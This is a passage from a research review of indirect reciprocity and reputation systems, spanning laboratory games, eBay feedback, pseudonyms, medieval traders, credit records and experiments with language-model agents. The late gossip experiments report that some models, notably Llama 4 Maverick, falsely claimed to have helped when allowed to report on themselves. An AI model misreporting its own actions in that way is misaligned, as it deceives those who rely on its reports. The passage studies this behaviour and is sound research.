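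Swakman and colleagues also classified 131 of the 160 participants by strategy. Participants of the most common type looked only at the recipient's own record. They helped 4 per cent of recipients with three refusals and 81 per cent of those with three gifts. A substantial minority responded to context. All but one of them responded to the context of refusals, as standing requires, and the other rewarded help to cooperative people, which is a mark of stern judging.

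Access to context did not clearly raise cooperation. Donors helped 60 per cent of the time when context was free, 51 per cent when it cost 5 points and 48 per cent when it was unavailable, but with so few groups these differences were not significant. Donors also chose whether to ask for context, so those who asked may have differed from those who never did.

Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, observed the same imbalance in a game of more than 50 rounds with a ratio of 3. Most participants looked at both kinds of information but gave priority to the act. They helped recipients who had helped somebody, regardless of who that person was.

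#### Good, bad or neither

Other researchers describe a donor to people and ask them to judge the donor's behaviour. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, found that people approved of helping anyone, disapproved of refusing to help a good recipient, and were neutral about refusing to help a bad one. In an older study by Mashima and Takahashi, people judged refusing to help a bad recipient positively. They also thought helping a bad recipient was more generous than helping a good one, but less appropriate.

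Tateishi and Imada took the same approach in their 2026 experiment. They first divided 604 participants in Japan into a "Klee" and a "Kandinsky" group according to which paintings they preferred. Each participant then rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. The donors differed in whether they had given, whether the recipient had a good record, and which groups the donor and the recipient belonged to. Participants rated a donor who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than one who refused a bad recipient. For donors who gave, the recipient's reputation changed the rating by only about 4 points. Participants again rated refusing to help a bad recipient as roughly neutral.

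So the two camps disagree partly about which baseline to compare a justified refusal with. It looks much better than an unjustified refusal but still worse than an act of help. Neither image scoring nor simple standing fits this pattern, since the two refusals count the same under image scoring, and a justified refusal counts as much as help under simple standing.

The ratings may fit standing (L1) better. Under that norm, helping anyone makes the donor good, and refusing a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. If "neutral" means "no change", the ratings match standing in all four situations. But the donors in Tateishi and Imada's scenarios had no earlier reputation, so a neutral rating could equally mean that people see a donor who refuses a bad recipient as between good and bad.

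Ratings may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would give to each donor, and the answers contradicted the scores. People were more willing to give to somebody who had refused a good recipient than to somebody who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada suggest that recipients who had given five times out of five may have seemed too generous to be likeable, but say they have no clear explanation. No money depended on the answers. In the experiment by Swakman and colleagues, decisions did involve money, and donors rewarded the justified refusal. The paid decisions deserve more weight here, because in the models a reputation matters only through the help it brings.

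#### What context costs

Much of the conflict makes sense if context takes effort to obtain and use. The players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment had to make their own decisions while keeping track of everyone else's history. Tateishi and Imada's participants only had to judge, and could not give a rating until they had correctly answered questions about the recipient's record. Swakman and colleagues deliberately kept the information simple, but the charge of 5 points, a fortieth of the cost of helping, still reduced requests.

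The idea is plausible, but these comparisons do not prove it, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Tateishi and Imada make the same point and propose varying the mental load directly.

In their own experiment, Tateishi and Imada tested whether people save effort by considering context only within their own group, where they expect reputations to matter. The results gave this idea limited support. When participants judged help, the recipient's reputation made about 6 points more difference if both donor and recipient belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other group. When they judged refusals, group membership made no clear difference, and they considered context for outsiders too. The researchers changed their planned analysis after registering it, but not their hypothesis. The groups were based on taste in paintings, so the experiment provides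 little evidence about groups with a history of conflict.

Under simple standing, help makes a donor good whoever receives it, so an observer needs to know about the recipient only after a refusal, which is one act in twenty if people help 95 per cent of the time. Under stern judging, help to a bad recipient counts against the donor, so the observer needs to know about the recipient after every act. Ignoring the context of help, as Swakman and Okada and their colleagues observed people doing, would therefore do no harm under simple standing but would undermine stern judging.

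People who never look at context cause a different problem. Suppose a share s of observers judge by image scoring and the rest by simple standing, and all of them help only those they consider good. A donor who refuses a bad recipient saves c but loses the help of the image scorers, which is worth sb on average. Leaving errors aside, refusing is the better choice only if

s < c/b.

Ule and colleagues found that roughly two thirds of conditional helpers ignored context. If the same proportion of observers do so, refusing to help a bad recipient is advantageous at Swakman and colleagues' benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.25. At a ratio of 3 it is not, and unconditional helpers would do better than discriminators. The mixture of norms that people bring to the laboratory could therefore remain stable when help is worth barely more than its cost, and start to break down when help is worth much more.

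Such a mixture may be stable rather than a sign that people are still learning. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) works out which equilibria of its model are evolutionarily stable and finds that several strategies coexist in every cooperative one. In the accompanying experiment, more than 75 per cent of participants used strategies from the set predicted to coexist. This is the closest link between laboratory behaviour and evolutionary stability among these studies, but the stability result comes from the model, and the experiment does not show whether selection would keep the strategies in the proportions needed for stability.

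## Reputation systems in markets and communities

In a laboratory game the experimenter keeps the record, but in markets and communities people can stay silent about what they saw, retaliate against someone who reports them, or start again under a new name. The cases below show what happened when the visibility of acts, the rules for reporting them or the lifetime of records varied. Like the laboratory experiments, they can't settle which norms are evolutionarily stable, because nobody tested a rival norm. People also mostly chose to take part in these systems, and courts backed some of them.

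### Signing up in front of the neighbours

Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, varied whether neighbours could see who had helped. A Californian electricity company wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when high demand threatened blackouts. Volunteers put up with some discomfort, and everyone on the grid benefited. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of 15 housing associations, usually beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others asked only for a code that neighbours could not trace.

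| Residents who signed up | Anonymous sheet | Visible sheet |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 residents | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Apartments | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Overall, the sign-up rate was nearly three times as high with visible sheets as with anonymous ones, but this comparison probably overstates the effect of visibility. The figures by housing type imply that about two thirds of the residents with visible sheets lived in apartments, compared with a quarter of those with anonymous sheets. With the same mix of housing in both groups, sign-ups would have roughly doubled, from 3.4 to 6.9 per cent. That is still a large effect for a change in the design of a form, given that a $25 payment raised sign-ups by only about 0.9 percentage points.

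The differences between residents fit a reputational explanation. Owners expect to stay longer than renters, and people in apartment buildings meet their neighbours more often, although the sheets there also hung in more conspicuous places. Among a further 1,005 residents, whose letters did not describe the scheme as a public good, visibility made no significant difference (6.1 against 8.6 per cent), as expected if neighbours disapprove only of failing to contribute to something shared. But the visible rate was almost the same as in the main trial. The gap shrank because more people signed up anonymously, which the reputational explanation doesn't predict.

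Nobody recorded whether volunteers later received more help from their neighbours, so the trial shows only that people behaved as if a good reputation were worth having. Its value depends on local norms. *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), a reprint of the study, describes a laboratory game in which visible contributions led to high cooperation in the United States. When other researchers repeated the game with students in Romania, visibility had no such effect, because the students did not sanction those who contributed little. This matches the models, in which a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it.

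### How eBay's ratings became inflated

On eBay, only the buyer and the seller know how a sale went, so a record exists only if one of them writes it. Until spring 2007, each could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published every rating immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 sales under this system. About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. Both partners left one in 64 per cent of sales, compared with the 49 per cent expected if they had decided independently.

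Buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other. This was useful when a sale went well, because a seller could offer a good rating in return for one, but it also discouraged complaints, because a seller could retaliate. When both partners left a bad rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Among sellers who answered a negative rating with another, the median delay was less than a day. Buyers had reason to worry about retaliation, since about 65 per cent of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score.

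Retaliation appeared in less than 1.2 per cent of the sales that both partners rated, but buyers avoided provoking it by leaving no rating or by waiting for the seller to rate first. As a result, two thirds of rated users had a perfect record. Dellarocas and Wood inferred from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 per cent of sales. In a sample from eBay's American site, buyers complained publicly about roughly 1 per cent of sales. The samples differ, but they suggest that roughly one dissatisfied buyer in twenty complained publicly.

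In the models, a buyer's silence would count as a perception error, since it makes a seller who cheated look no worse than one who didn't. The rate of such errors is fixed in the models, but on eBay it depended on whether the seller could retaliate with negative feedback, so direct reciprocity between buyer and seller was damaging the record that indirect reciprocity needs.

#### Two ways to stop retaliation

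eBay took advice from Bolton and colleagues, who compared two remedies. The first was to hide both ratings until each partner had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The second kept the open ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating of the seller, which the seller could not trace to them.

They tested these with 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, buyers bid for a good, and the winner paid before the seller chose what quality to deliver. The score in the table is the number of positive open ratings minus the number of negative ones.

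| | Old system | Hidden ratings | Added detailed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left an open rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest score at which trusting the seller paid | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Increase in gains from trade over the old system | – | 16% | 27% |

Only the 27 per cent increase was statistically significant. Both remedies made scores more informative, but hiding the ratings also removed a reason to leave one.

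eBay introduced detailed ratings in spring 2007. Sellers saw only their averages, and ratings dropped out after 12 months. The open ratings hardly changed, and most sellers kept a perfect open score, but very few had a perfect detailed one. About 15 per cent of buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating gave the same seller a positive open rating. The disguise worked. Sellers retaliated against 0.4 per cent of these buyers, compared with 47 per cent of those who were openly negative too. Bolton and colleagues also report that sellers with good detailed ratings became more likely to sell their goods and sellers with poor ones less likely, though eBay kept the figures confidential.

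The early field data have no control group, and evidence from other sites is more mixed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between partners' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings did not change significantly. The switch clearly made partners less likely to match each other's ratings, but it is unclear whether it led to more complaints.

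### What a new name costs everyone else

In the Cologne experiment, trusting a seller under the old system was profitable only once the seller had a score of 6, which put honest beginners at a disadvantage. Some distrust of beginners is unavoidable wherever people can discard a bad record by registering again. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

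In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who refuses to help saves 1. If new names are free and the community treats newcomers as well as established members, the player can return under a new name and keep that gain. A new name must therefore be worth at least 1 less than an established one to deter refusal. A recipient who is refused misses out on 3, so members could create this difference by refusing newcomers a third of the time on their first turn as recipient. Friedman and Resnick call such treatment paying dues.

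Honest newcomers face the dues too, because nobody can tell them from returning offenders. Each refusal wastes a net gain of 2, and the community loses about 0.67 per newcomer on average. That is 0.3 per cent of the gains from cooperation if members stay for 100 rounds, but nearly 7 per cent if they stay for five. Poor monitoring increases the loss. If only one refusal in ten reaches the record, the dues must make an offender lose at least 10, so every newcomer must face more than three refusals in a row.

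Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better than this when the population is large, players come and go, and people sometimes make mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, a community could welcome everyone and threaten to stop cooperating altogether after the first refusal. But when people do make them, an accidental refusal would soon trigger that threat and end cooperation.

Names that are easy to replace also limit how much punishment can deter. A bad mark that lasts ten years deters no more than one that lasts a month if its owner can take a new name tomorrow and accept a newcomer's poor treatment again. An entry fee can replace that treatment, but it keeps out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also discuss giving each person a free name that can't be replaced. An intermediary would issue the names, using encryption so that it couldn't tell which name belonged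 to whom.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis, Jewish traders in the medieval Muslim Mediterranean, could not easily change their identities because their names, birthplaces and relatives tied them to a known group. In the eleventh century they sent goods to overseas agents they could not watch, who could steal the goods or under-report the sale price. The economic historian Avner Greif argues that the merchants kept agents honest by sharing news of cheats in their letters and refusing, as a group, to employ them. Greif (2012) defends this account against its critics in *The Maghribi traders*.

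A collective boycott works only if merchants who lost nothing have a reason to join. In Greif's model, they avoid a known cheat because he must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 20 and will work for 20 more voyages on average, but a job with any one merchant lasts only four. An agent with a clean name will find another job when this one ends, so stealing would lose him the pay from all 20 voyages, and a premium of 1 per voyage is enough to deter him. A known cheat whom nobody else will hire has only his present job to lose, so deterring him takes a premium of 5. A merchant therefore does better to hire someone else.

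The boycott sustains itself in this model even if cheats are by nature as honest as other agents, and no one has to punish merchants who break it. A merchant who turns down a cheat saves money whatever observers think of the refusal, so the boycott avoids the problem that defeats image scoring.

The evidence comes mainly from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. In one case, other traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had and that no one would go into business with him. In another, a merchant in Egypt accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it. The leader of the local Jewish community consoled him by pointing out that the merchant had made false claims before and that people remembered them. Accusers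 apparently had reputations too, which is one safeguard against dishonest gossip, which causes problems in the models.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that trusted associates helped to enforce contracts informally, but find that this network was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded. In their view, European merchants combined reputation and law in much the same way.

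Part of the dispute is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie believe Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law, while Greif replies that the word in the letter, *majlis*, meant any place where people gathered. He also says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. In Yaḥyā's case, the merchant appealed to a court several times without result, then threatened to publicize the matter as far away as Jerusalem.

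Greif also compares the Maghribis with merchants in twelfth-century Genoa. By his count, the documents his critics use contain at least 550 Maghribi partners and agents, and their references identify six to ten Muslims in those roles. In Genoa, where he thinks merchants relied more on courts and on their own dealings with each agent, outsiders carried or sent at least 18 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents. The contrast is suggestive, but Maghribis wrote most of the surviving letters, so outsiders may be under-represented. Greif thinks this bias is unlikely because legal documents from the same collection record many other business ties between people of different faiths.

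The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif notes that his critics called the law the main mechanism in 2008 but said in 2012 that the evidence is too thin to rank law and reputation. Both sides now accept that reputation among traders outside the original pair helped to enforce agreements. They still disagree about whether the group had a boundary and how much the courts mattered. The letters can't show whether the boycotts would have worked without courts, because even on Greif's account the courts publicized misconduct and helped to define it.

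### Deleting bankruptcies from credit files

Borrowers can't easily change their names, so the law determines how long a bad record follows them. American credit bureaus must delete a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad marks after seven. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used the ten-year rule to study the effect of a bankruptcy record. Bureaus delete the record on a fixed schedule, so a sudden change when it disappears is unlikely to come from anything the borrower did.

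Borrowers whose files were otherwise good gained most from having the bankruptcy deleted. Among former bankrupts with credit scores just below the middle of the general population, the deletion moved the average person past 19 per cent of that population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, because lenders had many other reasons to refuse them.

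The higher scores lasted about a year. After 18 months, they were lower than the pre-deletion scores would have predicted. In Musto's larger sample, borrowers whose bankruptcy marks had been deleted owed about $8,200 more than expected by September 1997 and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Lenders had lost a useful warning and took on risks they would otherwise have declined. However, Musto did not measure lenders' profits, and he compared these borrowers with people who had no bankruptcy on file, rather than with bankrupts who kept their marks. Some of the late payment may therefore reflect lasting differences between the two groups that credit scores miss, rather than the extra credit.

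Later studies confirm the gain in credit and show who else is affected. In 2017 the bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from American files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that card limits rose by 6 per cent for people who lost such a record, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where records had been common, because lenders could no longer tell them from others there with a bad history. In Chile, a much larger deletion in 2012 stopped bureaus from reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, show that theory alone cannot predict whether such a deletion raises or lowers total borrowing. The result depends on how strongly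 each group wants credit and how much it costs to serve.

A mark can also do harm outside the market that produced it. Bos and Liberman's *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* finds that people in Sweden were more likely to have a job, and earned more, when records of their defaults disappeared sooner. *Bad Credit No Problem* finds no effect on jobs or earnings when bankruptcy marks disappear in the United States, although borrowing rises. There, a hidden bankruptcy still predicted trouble with credit but not how people fared at work, so an employer who rejected applicants over a past bankruptcy would have punished them without learning anything useful about how they would do the job.

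These studies measure what happens after a mark disappears, not how its expected lifetime affects behaviour beforehand. Bos and Liberman suggest the threat to a borrower's job may encourage repayment. Musto points to two opposing effects of the ten-year limit. Former bankrupts may borrow more carefully because they can regain a clean file, but people in financial trouble may be more willing to file for bankruptcy when they know the record will expire. The lifetime that the models recommend for bad marks depends on which effect is stronger, but researchers have no comparison group for measuring this when a rule applies to every bankrupt alike.

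## Experiments with language models and learning agents

Researchers can give the same AI agent a public record in one run and none in the next, whereas those who study markets or credit files have to take the reputation system as they find it. However, experiments with AI agents mostly measure trained dispositions. A language model gets its habits from human writing and from further training by its developer, and it doesn't become rarer when it earns little in an experiment. Agents trained by reinforcement learning do change with their payoffs, because they try out actions and repeat the ones that bring more reward. But each agent adjusts to its own rewards, while in evolutionary models successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones.

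### How language models judge a refusal

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, worked out the assessment rules of 21 language models from nine companies. Each prompt named two people, gave the model's earlier opinion of the recipient (good or bad), described the donor helping or refusing, and asked for a one-word verdict on the donor. Five wordings, 16 names and nine contexts produced 43,200 prompts. Verdicts could change with the wording or the names, so a model's norm consists of four percentages, one for each combination of the recipient's reputation and the donor's action, instead of four fixed verdicts. The table shows how often ten of the models judged the donor good. The companies released all 21 models between mid-2023 and February 2025, so none is current.

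| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 53% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | A lax simple standing |
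| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | Roughly simple standing |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Nearly everyone is good |

Apart from Llama 2 7B, the models largely agreed on how to judge donors who met a good recipient. They disagreed about donors who met a bad one, especially about whether the donor may refuse to help. In most model families, newer and larger versions had moved from image scoring towards simple standing.

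Glynatsi and colleagues' stability condition shows which of these norms discriminators could sustain if everyone shared the model's verdicts. Helping a good recipient must raise the donor's chance of a good verdict by more than c/b, and helping a bad one must raise it by less. Under GPT-4o's norm, helping a bad recipient raises the chance by 31 percentage points. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 the limit is 20 points, so unconditional helpers would earn more than discriminators and spread. With 1 per cent errors, only three of the 21 norms meet both requirements at that ratio: those of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. At a ratio of 3, the norms of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 2 do too. Most of the others fail, as image scoring does, because they reward help to bad recipients too much. Llama 2 7B fails because its norm hardly punishes anyone, so refusers can spread.

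Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who adopted a model's verdicts as their own. Each could always help, always refuse or discriminate, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. With public reputations and a ratio of 5, norms close to stern judging led to help in about 96 per cent of encounters, compared with 75 per cent for simple standing, 51 per cent for image scoring and 24 per cent for shunning. Most of the models' norms fell between image scoring and simple standing, and Llama 3.3 70B did best.

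When reputations were private, the order reversed. Llama 3.3 70B's norm led to almost no help, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's sustained a moderate level. Consulting the same model doesn't prevent disagreement here because each person brings their own opinion of the recipient, so two people who ask about the same refusal can get opposite verdicts. To remove that disagreement, the model would also have to keep the reputation records.

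#### How easily the verdicts change

Phi-4's 53 per cent comes from verdicts that changed with the prompt, although it resembles the neutral attitude that people show towards justified refusals in rating studies. The models were on average almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt stated the costs and asked for something concrete, such as money for food, than when it vaguely mentioned help. Changing only the sex or apparent region of the names shifted the average by up to nearly 10 per cent. Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often gave no verdict, especially when the donor had refused, and Pires and colleagues excluded those answers.

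They then added one of four instructions to the prompts for four of the models. Asking Phi-4 to consider what it would have done in the donor's place raised its approval of justified refusals from 53 to 84 per cent. Asking Llama 3.1 8B what would happen if everyone judged as it did made it condemn almost every donor, including 98 per cent of those who helped somebody good. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements barely changed under any of the instructions.

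The instruction that mentioned a goal of maximizing cooperation may have had the opposite effect. It pushed Gemini 1.5 Pro towards image scoring, with approval of helping bad recipients rising from 62 to 87 per cent and approval of refusing them falling from 70 to 44 per cent. Helping a bad recipient was now 43 percentage points more likely to earn a good verdict than refusing, so at a ratio of 5 with public reputations, discriminators could no longer sustain the norm. The model apparently equated "more cooperation" with approving of each act of help. Under private reputations, the same change would be an improvement.

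*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* also reports a test of language models on its rule for groups, "all good, help; one bad, halt". When the models had richer information about the people involved, they moved towards refusing help as punishment, but still didn't follow the whole rule.

#### Acting on the record

How a model judges other people may not match how it acts when its own reputation is at stake. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested how reputation affects the behavior of five small models from 2024 and 2025. They tell the model either that future opponents will see its choice on a public record or that the choice is anonymous, and compare how often it cooperates. Each game lasts one round and the model never meets those future opponents, so a good record brings it no benefit. A model that cooperates more when it is on the record must therefore be following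 a habit.

In repeated play with one partner, the models' weaknesses depended on their training. Models trained mainly to follow instructions (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) often failed to retaliate, so a selfish partner could exploit them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Olmo 3 7B Think), tended to take the immediate gain. A short reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal. These models seem to have been able to reciprocate already, but gave too little weight to later rounds without the reminder.

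### Language models that play one another

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment with whole populations, in which agents played a donation game over generations. The better earners survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before devising their own. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. This is the only language-model experiment in this section that includes selection, but the agents had access to one another's past behaviour, and the outcome depended on favourable starting conditions.

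*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines whether agents can do without a central record. It compares three kinds of monitoring. Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did. Under public monitoring, everyone sees it. Under gossip, only the pair sees it, but the recipient then posts a message that everyone can read.

#### When a good name is worth its cost

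In their game nobody meets the same partner twice, and each donor becomes a recipient at the next turn. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later, relative to a payoff now. An agent who keeps helping, and gets help in return, can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent who refuses and never gets help again can expect 0. Helping is therefore at least as good if

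γ ≥ c/b,

which is the threshold for tit-for-tat with patience in place of the chance of another round. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under this condition, with public monitoring or with gossip, if the game has no known end. Under private monitoring they find that refusal is the only equilibrium. (Their proof assumes that others react only to public information. That excludes the chains of refusals which could, in theory, carry a punishment back to the offender in a small group.) A known last round also rules out help. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

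The proofs establish little about robustness. For public monitoring, they use a strategy in which everyone refuses forever after a single refusal, so one mistaken refusal would end all cooperation. For gossip, they use a strategy in which recipients truthfully report what donors did, and donors refuse anyone a recipient has reported for refusing.

This second strategy has the same flaw as image scoring, in that it penalizes justified refusals. A donor with a clean record who refuses to help someone with a report against them gets a report herself, so she would do better to help. The proof doesn't check this case. The condition γ ≥ c/b still works if the recipient's message also makes clear that the refusal was justified, though the recipient gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth about that.

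#### Eight models with and without gossip

Nine copies of a model played together with b = 5 and c = 1, so the threshold for γ was 0.2. The prompts described each agent as rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own payoff. After each donation, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short public message. Each run lasted 36 rounds with one donor per round, so each agent was the donor only four times. Each condition had five runs. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. The table shows how often donors helped. γ was 0.99 except in the third column of figures.

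| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
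| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |

Every model helped more often when there was gossip. In theory, only the conditions in the second column allow any help in equilibrium, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini matched that prediction almost perfectly. With gossip, GPT-4o mini almost always helped, whether or not helping was to its advantage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate too much.

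The contrast is less clear than this suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because the same model ran with and without thinking, and it followed most of the pattern even without thinking. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which Zhu and colleagues count as a reasoning model, helped about half the time when the future hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which a seller always earns more from the current sale by supplying low quality. Sellers run by o4-mini supplied high-quality goods 82 per cent of the time without reviews, and adding reviews made almost no difference. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, reviews raised the share from 11 to 99 per cent.

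The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen with gossip have standard errors between 16 and 24 points, so some runs must have ended with far more help than others. One would expect this if both universal help and universal refusal are equilibria and the first few acts decide which one a group reaches.

The models responded to described incentives rather than real ones. Games with "no known end" also stopped after 36 rounds, so o4-mini's change from 2 to 98 per cent came from the prompt's description of the game's length. With nine agents, a longer game would have made some pair meet twice. Similarly, γ was a number in the prompt, and no agent lost anything by waiting.

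#### Refusers, liars and bare signals

Zhu and colleagues also added agents that did not play fair. In one test, an agent always refused to help and never posted anything, and the other agents helped it less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and invented complaints about everybody else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

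Some of the false messages were errors rather than strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once warmly thanked a donor who had just refused to cooperate, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor who had helped. These are like the assessment errors in models of reputation, except that here the observer also broadcasts them.

Two changes to the messages reduced help more than the hostile agents did. In the first, donors could post a true or false report on their own behaviour alongside the recipient's report. In the second, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1. The table gives the rates of help when γ is 0.99 and the game has no known end.

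| Model | Open gossip | Donors also report on themselves | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |
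| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |

Cooperation collapsed in three of the eight models when they could report on their own acts. Llama 4 Maverick told the truth about its own acts in only 15 per cent of rounds, the same share in which it helped, which suggests that it nearly always claimed to have helped. Qwen3-235B wrote in one explanation of its choice that its first recipient would contradict a lie about helping, but that others might not know whom to believe. Every copy of the model could reason the same way, so they all ended up with nothing. The thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always told the truth, and o4-mini did so 97 per cent of the time.

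With bare signals, o4-mini helped 20 per cent of the time when nobody had said what the signals meant, and 99 per cent when everyone knew that 1 stood for approval. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such signals can't fully replace gossip in words, because four models still helped less than with open gossip. But each of those gaps is no larger than about one standard error. Most of the benefit of language in this game seems to come from the meanings of praise and criticism that the models already share. Those shared meanings come from training, whereas players in models of indirect reciprocity start with a norm the modeler gives them.

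These experiments come close to testing whether a norm is evolutionarily stable, but they don't settle the question. Zhu and colleagues rightly compared a few refusers' earnings with everyone else's, but they didn't do the same for unconditional helpers, the rivals that undermine image scoring. Copies of one model also resemble one another far more than different companies' agents would. Finally, agents that did badly kept playing until the run ended, so a norm would have survived even if its rivals could have beaten it.

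### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learning agents learn from their payoffs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when such learners keep cooperating. The agents estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation, usually choose the one with the higher estimate, and occasionally try the other. Behaviour is stable if agents return to it after their estimates have drifted slightly. This requires the usual action in each situation to be strictly the best one, given how everyone else behaves. Evolutionary stability depends instead on the total earnings of whole strategies, so behaviour can be stable by one standard but not the other.

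For learners who judge by image scoring, the condition is

γq > c/b,

where q is the chance that an agent can see its partner's reputation and γ again measures patience. Nowak and Sigmund's old condition was q > c/b, so impatience makes the information requirement stricter. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents who see every reputation need a γ above 1/3, and agents who see half of them need one above 2/3. If they see less than a third, no amount of patience is enough.

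This doesn't restore the case for image scoring, because Geng and colleagues fixed part of the agents' behaviour in advance. The agents always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones, so they couldn't discover that helping everybody yields a higher payoff. For the leading eight, the condition becomes γ > c/b when agents can see nearly all reputations. In simulations, agents that started by refusing everyone learned each of the eight cooperative strategies. But they learned only how to act, and the assessment rule stayed fixed and public throughout.

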